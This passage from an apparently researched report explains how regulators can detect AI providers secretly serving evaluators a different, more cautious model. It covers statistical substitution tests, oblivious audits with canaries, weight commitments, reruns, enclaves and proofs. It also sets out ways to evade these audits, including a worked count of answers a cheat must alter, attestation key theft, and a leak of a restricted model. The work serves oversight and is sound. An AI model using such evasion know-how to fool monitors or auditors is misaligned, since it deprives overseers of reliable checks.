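Her choice of prompts matters as much as the accounts she uses. A provider could give the regulator the public model for everyday questions and a more cautious one for questions about pathogens, and a comparison that used only everyday questions would miss the difference. She should therefore include some of the dangerous requests that the safety test covers. If the model gave harmful help with 2 per cent of these on the official connection and 5 per cent on the public one, she would need about 600 requests on each connection to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Providers may suspend accounts that send such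 requests, and she can't ask for an exemption without revealing which accounts are hers, so she would have to spread the requests over many accounts.

A comparison of harm rates directly answers the question a regulator cares about most, but it only uses whether each reply is harmful. A test that uses the whole text of each reply can sometimes detect a substitution with fewer queries.

### Do the replies come from one distribution?

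Language models usually give varied replies to the same prompt, so two connections to the same model will rarely return identical text. The evaluator has to test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. One common method, the maximum mean discrepancy test, compares how similar replies are within each connection to how similar they are between the two.

Suppose a question has two possible one-letter answers. Customers get A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, while the regulator gets A 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent. Two customer replies match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two regulator replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One reply from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The squared discrepancy adds the two within-connection figures and subtracts twice the cross-connection one:

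0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

If both connections had the same distribution, the result would be zero. For longer replies, the test can count the positions where two replies have the same token.

The discrepancy measured from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero, even when the distributions are identical. The evaluator therefore pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the original one, she concludes that the connections differ. An honest provider will fail this test about 5 per cent of the time.

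Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether this test and several others could catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model. One way to make a model cheaper to run is to compress it by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The researchers trained text classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models, but the classifiers identified the compressed versions only 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

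The discrepancy test could detect compression in some larger models if every reply came from the compressed version. When only a fifth of replies did, it raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. Simpler checks did no better. Models asked to identify themselves named their family at most, and could be told in a system prompt to give another name. Llama-3-70B's score on a general knowledge benchmark also changed little, from 78.2 per cent before compression to 77.8 per cent after it.

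These results are less discouraging for a regulator than for a customer. A company that compresses a model wants its behaviour to stay the same, but a model made for a regulator has to behave differently on something that matters, so the right prompts should reveal a larger difference. The loss of power under partial swapping is more worrying, because a provider hiding a dangerous skill may need to change only the few replies that would show it.

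Log-probabilities are more sensitive to changes in a model than text is. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and averaged its log-probabilities, because they vary slightly between runs. This detected a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. A regulator could afford to run this check every day. But both connections would have to return log-probabilities, and Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic's public API returned none. They also found that the values shift with hardware and software, so a small difference doesn't prove that the weights have changed.

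### Ranking each public reply

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the suspect connection. The test compares that reply with 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model. It scores each reply by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words fall, then ranks the suspect reply among the other 100. If the suspect connection uses the same model, its replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If they keep landing near one end, the models probably differ.

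The test is hard for a provider to recognise because it can use ordinary conversations, sent once each. Zhu and colleagues calculated the probability that it detected a swap with 100 queries, averaged over every possible share of swapped replies. For hidden system prompts that removed a model's restraints, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90. For a regulator, the equivalent would be a hidden prompt that made a model more cautious, which the researchers didn't test. The averages were 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits, but only about 0.05 for two of the three models compressed to 8 bits.

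Their tests of commercial services also show that a trivial difference can easily look like a substitution. One company's server left out the space at the start of each reply, and the discrepancy test flagged the server every time. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it 21 per cent of the time.

### Allowing for honest variation

Companies that host the same open-weight model choose different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the discrepancy and rank tests so that these honest choices would not trigger an alarm. After the adjustment, neither test could detect a provider that swapped 10 per cent of 200 replies.

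Their own method relies on the fact that an honest setting shifts all the replies together, while a partial swap leaves a few odd replies among normal ones. It has three steps:

1. Score each reply by how improbable it is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical replies.
2. Find the one temperature that best centres the scores of the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of honest settings.
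3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce. The threshold was between five and eight replies out of 200.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10 per cent swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. Its worst result came when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, which it almost never detected in long replies. This matters to regulators because a provider looking for a convincing stand-in would naturally start with a close relative of the public model.

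The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. An evaluation interface could fill that gap if it returned log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. She could then buy replies through an ordinary account and have the official model score them. Replies that the official model would hardly ever produce suggest that customers are getting something else. The server should calculate the scores over the full vocabulary, because in one test of long replies, *API-TAIL*'s detection rate fell from 69 to 8 per cent when only the 20 most likely tokens at each position were available. The provider could still return false scores, so the method is most useful when the regulator has independent proof of which weights the server is running.

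Even a good test will produce false alarms if the regulator uses it often. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, weekly tests of an honest provider would have a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm in a year. After an alarm, the regulator should therefore repeat the test with new prompts and request the provider's version records before anyone accuses the provider.

A cooperative provider could make its models easier to recognise. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each model a secret list of words and trained a small add-on to make the model use those words slightly more often in its reasoning summaries. An auditor with the list could count them. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the method caught between 97 and 100 per cent of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. Translating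 the summaries into another language and back reduced the lowest detection rate to 57 per cent.

The method suits customers better than regulators. Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so a more cautious version would count as the same model, and the add-on might well work on it. The method also verifies only the summary, and a provider could generate the answer separately.

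### Passing without a second model

A company could deceive the regulator without running two models at once. It could show the regulator an acceptable model and later replace it with one that gives the same answers to the regulator's questions but different answers to everything else. Repeating those questions would not reveal the replacement.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility for yes-or-no classifiers in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*. They proved that if a type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling, because the answer to one question puts no limit on how the company's next model will answer the others.

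They also measured how much accuracy a company would lose by choosing the settings that make its model hardest to audit instead of the most accurate ones. They tested four types of model on three datasets, and the loss was less than 1 per cent in ten of the twelve combinations. The models were small and worked on tables of data about students, defendants and incomes. Large language models are far more flexible, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller for them, although nobody has measured the loss at that scale.

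The team concluded that regulators need more than black-box access, but in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show that even auditors with full access can miss some manipulation. They edited a classifier's parameters to reverse its decision about one person while leaving every other prediction they scored unchanged. An auditor could detect the edit from the training code and data, but not from black-box queries. If a developer instead trains many reasonable models and submits the one that gives the answer it wants, the code and data also look normal. An auditor can catch this only if the developer has registered in advance how it will choose a model.

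A frontier company could do something similar by picking whichever checkpoint does best on the regulator's published test. The regulator can make this harder by drawing the test questions at random from a large secret collection after the company has committed to a version. It should also use new questions whenever it repeats the test.

### Hiding which answers count

Secret questions stop being secret when the provider's server receives them. The oblivious audit, which Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 with a mostly different team from the 2024 paper, lets the provider see all the possible questions but hides which ones the auditor will use. For the audit of two groups' approval rates described earlier, it has four steps:

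1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the full list of answers. It can't change any answer afterwards without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones they are.
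4. It compares the approval rates of the two groups in the 400 answers and decides whether the gap is within the limit.

The third step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. To fetch answer 3 of five, the auditor prepares the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts each number so that the provider can't tell the 1 from the zeros. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. The other answers are multiplied by zero, so the total is answer 3, and only the auditor can decrypt it. A faster version of this method took about 0.12 seconds per query on a one-gibibyte database (slightly more than a gigabyte). The auditor still learns only 400 answers, which matters to a company that considers its model a trade secret.

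The protocol also uses canary queries, whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps because it bought them through a public account. If the provider alters even one canary, the auditor has caught it. Some canaries may look suspicious enough for the provider to leave alone, so the calculation includes an effectiveness, q, which is the chance that a canary passes for an ordinary query. If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor includes k canaries, the chance of catching it is:

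1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

In an ordinary audit with 200 applications from each group, a company one percentage point over the limit needs to change only two answers. With five canaries and an effectiveness of 0.8, the auditor catches the company about 2 per cent of the time.

In the oblivious audit, the company doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will retrieve, so it must narrow the gap across all 2,000. It also needs a safety margin in case the random sample overstates the gap. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, Godinot and colleagues calculate the margin as √(2 ln(80)/200), or about 0.21. Each altered answer narrows the gap by 1/1,000, so the company alters (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000 answers, or about 220. With the same five canaries, the auditor would now catch the company 37 per cent of the time.

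### Would a cheat really need 220 changes?

The jump from 2 to 37 per cent is impressive but depends on how the company behaves. The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough to pass with a probability of at least 95 per cent, not that the company needs that many. The paper's claim that the protocol forces a company to make substantially more changes is therefore stronger than its proof.

The formula for the margin is cautious so that it holds for any model. A company could estimate the real margin from its own approval rates. The table below shows this estimate for a company that approves about half of all applicants and has a true gap of 26 percentage points, under a law that allows 25.

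| Answers altered out of 2,000 | Share altered | Chance of passing | Chance that five canaries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 41 per cent | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 per cent | About 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| About 80 | 4 per cent | About 95 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 220 | 11 per cent | Almost certain | 37 per cent |

By changing ten answers, the company can bring the gap across the whole candidate set down to the limit. That is 0.5 per cent of the answers, the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries are no more likely to catch the company than in an ordinary audit. Hiding the questions increases the share of answers that a company has to falsify only because the company wants to be safe from an unlucky sample.

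In the first row of the table, a company that breaks the rule and alters nothing still passes 41 per cent of the time, because a sample of 400 is too small to reliably detect a gap of one point over the limit. Retrieving 1,600 of the 2,000 answers would make the result much more accurate, but the company would also need a smaller margin. About 28 changes would then give it a 95 per cent chance of passing, and five canaries would catch it only 5 or 6 per cent of the time.

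Godinot and colleagues also ran simulations on three real datasets, in which the oblivious audit roughly doubled the chance of detection per canary. For a model that predicts reoffending, the chance that 50 canaries would expose a racial gap rose from 68 to 90 per cent. The doubling is largely a result of setting the limit at half of each model's true gap, so that a company in an ordinary audit had to hide only half of it. In the oblivious audit, the required safety margin was larger than the limit in all seven settings, so the company removed the whole gap, which required altering twice the share of answers.

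The protocol is still worth having because a company can no longer guarantee a pass by changing two answers, as it can when it knows the questions. The company also commits itself to answers on 2,000 applications, and the regulator can buy more of the public answers later and compare them. But the chance of catching a cheat depends mostly on the number of canaries. If a company alters 0.5 per cent of its answers, the chance of catching it is 2 per cent with five canaries, 18 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 500. A regulator that can buy public answers cheaply should buy more canaries before it enlarges the candidate set.

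### Long replies and agents

The oblivious audit can't stop a provider from using a special model for the entire candidate set. In the fairness example, that model would at least have to be fairer on all 2,000 applications. In a test of dangerous requests, a more cautious model could refuse every candidate with almost no downside for the company, and the auditor would see refusals whichever answers it retrieved. The auditor could detect the substitution only by comparing these answers with the public product's.

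The mathematics extends fairly easily to language models if each reply is classified as one of two outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, because one altered reply then changes the harm rate by a known amount. Canaries are harder to adapt because a chatbot, unlike a loan classifier, may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The best canaries would be requests that the public model treats consistently. If the public model answers a request in 50 out of 50 attempts through ordinary accounts, but the model refuses it through the official connection, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

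Cost is another obstacle, because hiding 400 questions among 2,000 makes the provider generate five times as many replies. At the same ratio, a 30,000-run agent test would need 150,000 runs, raising the bill from about $120,000 to $600,000. The transcripts would total about 120 gigabytes, but Godinot and colleagues tested retrieval only up to about 8 gigabytes, where each query already took 3.6 seconds. The provider could instead use an agreed program to reduce each run to a verdict, which the auditor could then retrieve privately.

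The candidate set also has to be complete before the audit starts, so an evaluator can't adapt her next prompt to the last reply, which is how experts usually search for weaknesses. In agent tests, if she runs the tools on her own machines, she would have to do so for all 150,000 runs to keep the provider from learning which ones count.

Statistical comparison is easier to adapt to agents. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many services discard the model's text when it calls a tool and show only the action. It also warns that an honest provider's system prompt can distort the text enough for a text-based test to wrongly indicate substitution. The paper's test instead compares how often the model chooses each tool, which the paper found depends much less on such settings.

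A provider could also switch models partway through a long run. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies such switches and warns that a provider could hide one by switching late and keeping the original model's text in the history, because the new model picks up some of the old one's style. The paper's most successful test gives the official model the same history and compares what each model writes next. It detected 81 per cent of switches for closed models and at least 90 per cent for models the researchers ran themselves. An evaluator could apply this test to a long run from a public account by copying the history up to each of several random points into the official connection and comparing the next action.

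## Proving which weights produced the answer

Comparing replies can show that two connections probably lead to different models, but not which weights produced a particular reply. Casino regulators can check slot machines more directly, by examining the program itself.

A slot machine is a computer, and someone who changes its program can steal from the casino. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023) describes the usual defence. The manufacturer sends its software to a testing laboratory such as Gaming Laboratories International, where Toms works. The laboratory checks the software against the local rules and calculates its fingerprint with a hash function. An inspector can later calculate the fingerprint of the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare it with the laboratory's.

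Inspectors traditionally had to switch the machine off, remove its storage and test it in a separate device. In the newer method, the inspector plugs in a laptop and the machine calculates its own fingerprint. This is much faster, but a hacked machine could report the correct fingerprint anyway. Toms replies that the laboratory approved the software that does the calculation, and that inspectors can still remove the storage for an outside check. The outside check is the better safeguard, because a hacker may have replaced the software since the laboratory approved it.

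Under one option in a Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission (2025) rule, the central computer mixes a randomly chosen number into the fingerprint calculation, so a gaming machine can't pass by repeating a memorised fingerprint. But a machine with a spare copy of the approved program could calculate the right answer for any number while running a different program.

An AI provider could easily keep a spare copy too. In *Part E*, Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires server-based games to pass a software check before they start, at regular intervals and whenever it asks. The same schedule would suit AI servers, but the check would have to show that the approved weights are producing the replies, not just that they are stored on a disk.

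### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a signed commitment to the weights and everything else that can change a reply, including the system prompt, the filters, the sampling code, the serving software and the program that splits text into tokens. If the provider fingerprints each component separately and then fingerprints the list, the regulator can see, for example, that an update changed the system prompt but not the weights.

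According to the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*, the state fingerprints approved gambling software with the hash functions SHA-1 and MD5. Researchers have created pairs of different files that share a fingerprint under each of these old functions, so a dishonest supplier might prepare two versions of a program with the same fingerprint. AI providers should use a newer function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found such a pair.

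Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". Since a company can sell several models under one name, a regulator should record the commitment in its findings. It then needs evidence that the committed weights produced the replies it tested. It can get this by rerunning some of the queries, by having the provider run the model in protected hardware, or by demanding a mathematical proof.

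### Running the query again

Suppose North, the fictional provider from earlier examples, has published its commitment. A verifier that both sides trust could check North's replies like this:

1. North's server logs every prompt, reply, random seed and setting.
2. Once North can no longer change the log, the verifier picks some replies at random.
3. The verifier loads the weights on its own machine and checks that their fingerprint matches the commitment.
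4. It feeds each prompt and reply through the model and calculates which token the model should have picked at every position.
5. It scores the differences and decides whether they are larger than honest hardware would produce.

The verifier can't just ask for the same reply again and compare the text. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition, as can different chips and software.

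These errors are tiny, but they sometimes change which token ranks highest, which alters the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs at a temperature of zero.

Their method, published in November 2025, avoids this problem by checking each token against the text that actually came before it, so an early difference doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. The verifier can also check every position in one pass, which processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing a reply. Rerunning 1 per cent of North's replies would add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to its computing load.

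The method also requires a shared random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so the token an honest server returns is almost fully determined.

In the virology example, North's model gave A a log-probability of −0.60 and C one of −0.92. Suppose a seed adds 0.30 to A and 1.10 to C at a temperature of 1. The totals are −0.30 and 0.18, so the server should answer C. The verifier's hardware might round differently and get −0.31 and 0.19, which still gives C. If North's log records A, the verifier finds a gap of 0.50, far more than rounding would cause.

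In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the right model with the same seed. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes, such as compressing the values a model stores about earlier text, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit compression of the weights, which the rank test mostly missed, from a few thousand tokens.

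A second version of the method compares activations. The provider and the verifier each use the same randomly generated formula to combine thousands of activations into a few numbers, then compare the results. This version needs no shared sampling seed. It detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens and sent 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier activation checks.

Activations show only that the committed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Having another model write the text wouldn't save a provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive model to get the right activations. But a provider that wants to look safe could have a more cautious model write a refusal, then feed that refusal through the committed model and record valid activations. A regulator therefore needs the token check, with activations as an optional addition.

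The provider should not choose the seeds, because if a model refuses a dangerous request half the time, the provider could find a seed that produces a refusal in about two attempts. The regulator should set the seeds for its own queries. For other traffic, the server could calculate each seed from the request number and a secret value that the regulator changes daily and reveals to the server only inside protected hardware.

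Checking only at a temperature of zero would avoid the need for seeds, but the provider could then use the right model at that temperature and a different one at all others. The verifier also needs the provider's exact sampling code and, ideally, the same type of chip. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different hardware, the method did not reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the three models.

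The biggest obstacle is that the verifier needs the weights. A company may reasonably refuse to send them to an outside laboratory, but the verifier could run the check in a secure enclave.

### Making repeated runs identical

A server that always added numbers in the same order would make the comparison simpler, because any difference would then be suspicious. Some software keeps the same order whatever the batch size, but it can be slow. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415.

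LLM-42 lets the server generate a reply at normal speed, then recalculates short stretches of it in a fixed order. The server releases the tokens that match and, if there is a mismatch, goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. Only requests that need repeatable output require the extra computation, which suits a commercial service but is a problem for a secret audit. If only the regulator asks for repeatable output, the provider can recognise its queries, so the server should also apply the method to a random share of ordinary traffic.

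*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that are meant to give repeatable results. As a verifier would, one test compared a model's next-token scores while it was writing a reply with its scores when it read the finished text. With one set of SGLang's calculation routines, only 3 of 384 results for a small Llama model matched exactly. Both programs had mismatches in every test on a small Gemma model. A regulator that treated every mismatch as cheating would have accused an honest provider.

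Vosti produced identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. Its creators also used software to prove that batching and memory management can't change its results, though the proof relies on some unverified components. Vosti generated replies faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's, and more slowly than both programs in their ordinary modes. It guarantees repeatability only when the model, hardware and software stay the same. It doesn't guarantee correct output, since a server can make the same mistake every time.

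### Hardware that identifies its software

An enclave can also make reruns unnecessary, because its signed statement, called an attestation, identifies the software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip calculates fingerprints of its firmware and software.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the unlocking key inside.
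3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the locking key with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The provider and the regulator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of software they have approved.
5. The provider encrypts its weights with the locking key, the regulator does the same with its questions, and both send them in.
6. The enclave fingerprints the weights and the questions, runs the test and signs a statement that connects them to the result.
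7. A public log records the statement.

The same system can later serve the public. The enclave checks the weights against the audited model's fingerprint in the log and does not start if they don't match. Each customer receives a signed statement linking the prompt and the reply to the audited model and its test score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could show a regulator which audited model gave it.

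The prototype ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics chip without protection. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, while the fuller version on the graphics chip answered 58.9 per cent, although compression wasn't the only difference between the two. The design lets a provider test the compressed model and then deploy the full one, with proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. A regulator shouldn't accept this arrangement when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the full model may be able to do things the compressed one can't.

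Newer chips can run models under protection with little loss of output. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chip by 4 to 8 per cent. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with some standard set-ups. They work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but they ran the same model on the same machine with protection on and off. Their largest test of running a model used eight chips in one machine, and they didn't measure models that run across several machines, as the largest frontier models may.

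*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that protection on Nvidia's H200 slows small batches and short prompts the most. A regulator that sends short questions one at a time might therefore see slower replies than a busy commercial service would.

### A public log of approved software

Apple already uses attestation and a public log for some of its AI features. It publishes the fingerprint of every software release that runs on the servers behind these features, in a log from which it can't delete entries unnoticed, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers whose attested fingerprint appears in the log can read it. In 2024 Apple also released tools for inspecting the software and checking the log, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

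Apple built the system to protect users' privacy, but hiding who sent each request would be just as useful to a regulator. An outside company hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The equipment that assigns requests to servers can't read them either. A provider with the same arrangement couldn't send the regulator to a special server, because it wouldn't know which requests came from the regulator.

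The log doesn't show that the software is harmless, so someone has to inspect the software itself. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its software, which would be too late for a regulator that wants to check a model at launch. Anonymous requests would also make it harder for an AI company to suspend people who seek help with weapons. The company could withhold new credentials from suspicious accounts, but its filters would need a way to report abuse without revealing which requests belonged to the regulator.

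### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on TEE.fail, an attack that let researchers extract such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Two related attacks had appeared weeks earlier. Someone with a stolen key could also fake the protection of Nvidia's AI chips and run a model unprotected while the attestation looked valid.

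The attacks require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are therefore safer, and that fixing the underlying weakness requires hardware changes. Guards can keep outsiders away, but a regulator is also worried about the provider, which has the necessary physical access if it owns the data centre.

An independent data centre could hold the machines used for testing, and the regulator could seal them, as casino inspectors do with slot machines. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, fits a switch that detects tampering and has an outside observer monitor the checks. A frontier company with hundreds of thousands of chips might find such measures expensive, but the regulator could begin with the machines that handle its tests and a random selection of the others.

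Enclaves and reruns also work well together. In *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a company's design for a commercial AI service, the operator signs a receipt for every reply and publishes an encrypted log. If someone disputes a reply, several verifiers rerun it in enclaves, which receive the key to the log only after proving that they run the approved software. The verifiers then vote on whether their output is identical to the original. The design relies on financial penalties and on honest verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the voting power, but a regulator could use the same steps with three or four accredited laboratories. A provider would then have to corrupt several of them to hide a substitution.

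### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that some set of weights both matches the published commitment and produces this reply from this prompt. The regulator learns nothing else about the weights or the model's intermediate values. The proof requires neither trusted hardware nor giving the regulator a copy of the weights.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose North says that multiplying two grids of numbers, W and X, gives a third grid, Y. If each grid has 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation takes a trillion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and compare W(Xr) with Yr, which takes only 300 million multiplications. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind on commitments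 to the numbers, so the checker never sees the numbers.

Producing the proof is the hard part. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

Lim and Yong reduced the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. They divided Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and had the computer commit to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. Only then did it select three chunks at random, and it proved those along with the first and last ones. The times come from a single run on a server with 2 terabytes of memory:

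| Stage | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the model and commit to its weights | 5.4 hours | Once per model |
| Run the model | 13.5 hours | Every inference |
| Commit to the values between chunks and prove five chunks | 21 minutes | Every inference |
| Verify the proof without the weights | 46 seconds | Every inference |

Each inference therefore took about 13.9 hours in total, and the model could handle only eight tokens of text. Most of that time was spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic, which the proof requires, rather than on the proof itself. Faster software could help a lot, but it would have to be thousands of times faster before a regulator could use it on ordinary replies.

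The sample also misses most errors. If one of the 161 chunks eligible for random selection is wrong, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9 per cent, of selecting it. Catching the same error with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits. Proving every chunk would avoid this, but Lim and Yong did so only for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, where it took 21 minutes for up to eight tokens. An outside source must also make the random choice after the provider has committed to its values. Otherwise a cheating provider can keep altering them until the sample misses the false part. The timed runs didn't use an outside source.

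Lim and Yong state that the proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* also aren't zero-knowledge and may reveal information about the weights. The proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model. For TinyLlama, that version chose the same next token as the original at about 85 per cent of positions. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to the public for the proofs to cover the model people use.

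For now, rerunning queries in an enclave is far more practical than using zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs could become useful for a few disputed replies, especially where the company won't let its weights leave its premises and the regulator doesn't trust the company's hardware.

### The model that everyone else gets

All of these methods can work correctly while the public gets a different model. North could commit to a cautious model, run it for the regulator and prove every reply, then serve its customers a model it never committed to. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test queries and sends only those to the genuine model, so the proofs for those queries would be valid. North could also use the same weights everywhere but give the public weaker filters or a different system prompt.

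To close this gap, the provider would have to commit to every configuration it uses, including those for its own staff, and send each reply with a signed receipt that identifies the configuration. The regulator could then check random samples of real traffic. At the end of each hour, North would commit to its numbered log, and a public random number would determine which replies to check. North could delete the other conversations on its normal schedule. An enclave would rerun the selected conversations and report only the configuration and whether the reply matched, so officials wouldn't have to read anyone's messages.

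The rerun should cover the filters and the router as well as the model. If a filter blocked a prompt before it reached the model, the model produced no reply to check against the weights, but the enclave can check whether the committed filter would have blocked the prompt.

This only works if the log is complete. The regulator can test that by buying replies through ordinary accounts and checking that they appear in the log. If North randomly omitted 5 per cent of its traffic, 60 purchases would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing reply. Customers' software could help by rejecting replies without a valid receipt, much as iPhones won't send data to unlisted servers. North would then have to list a configuration publicly before serving it to those customers.

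Internal use is harder to check, because the regulator can't buy a staff account. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can demand the access that employees have, so its evaluators could send queries through the company's own tools and look for them in the same log. They could also compare the log with the total computing done on the company's chips. If North's chips performed 10²⁵ operations in a month and the logged requests account for only 60 per cent of them, North should have to explain the rest. Much of the rest may be training, so the regulator would also need training records before concluding that an unlisted model was running.

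## Security risks the interface creates

A regulator's connection could reach unreleased models, versions without safeguards and the values inside a model, so spies and thieves would have good reason to attack it. Outsiders have already reached a restricted model through an evaluator's account. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

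Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story, relied on an unnamed source and on documents. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, so a monitor looking only for dangerous requests would probably have missed it.

### The RUSI risk matrix

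In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues mapped the security risks of outside testing for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three online workshops and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier companies attended the workshops. Companies benefit if people believe that access is dangerous, but the report argues against blanket restrictions. It describes seven risks:

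- **Model theft:** copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's replies.
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about a company's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreaks:** getting past the safeguards with prompts or hidden instructions.
- **Accidental exposure:** leaking sensitive material by mistake.
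- **Credential compromise:** stealing an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** using access that should have ended with the test.

A matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, and to "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm. The report's summary counts six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and "low" means that the access helps only indirectly. The remaining cells are "medium" or not applicable.

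| Kind of access | Rated high for | Rated low for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Jailbreaks | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | None |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence | None |
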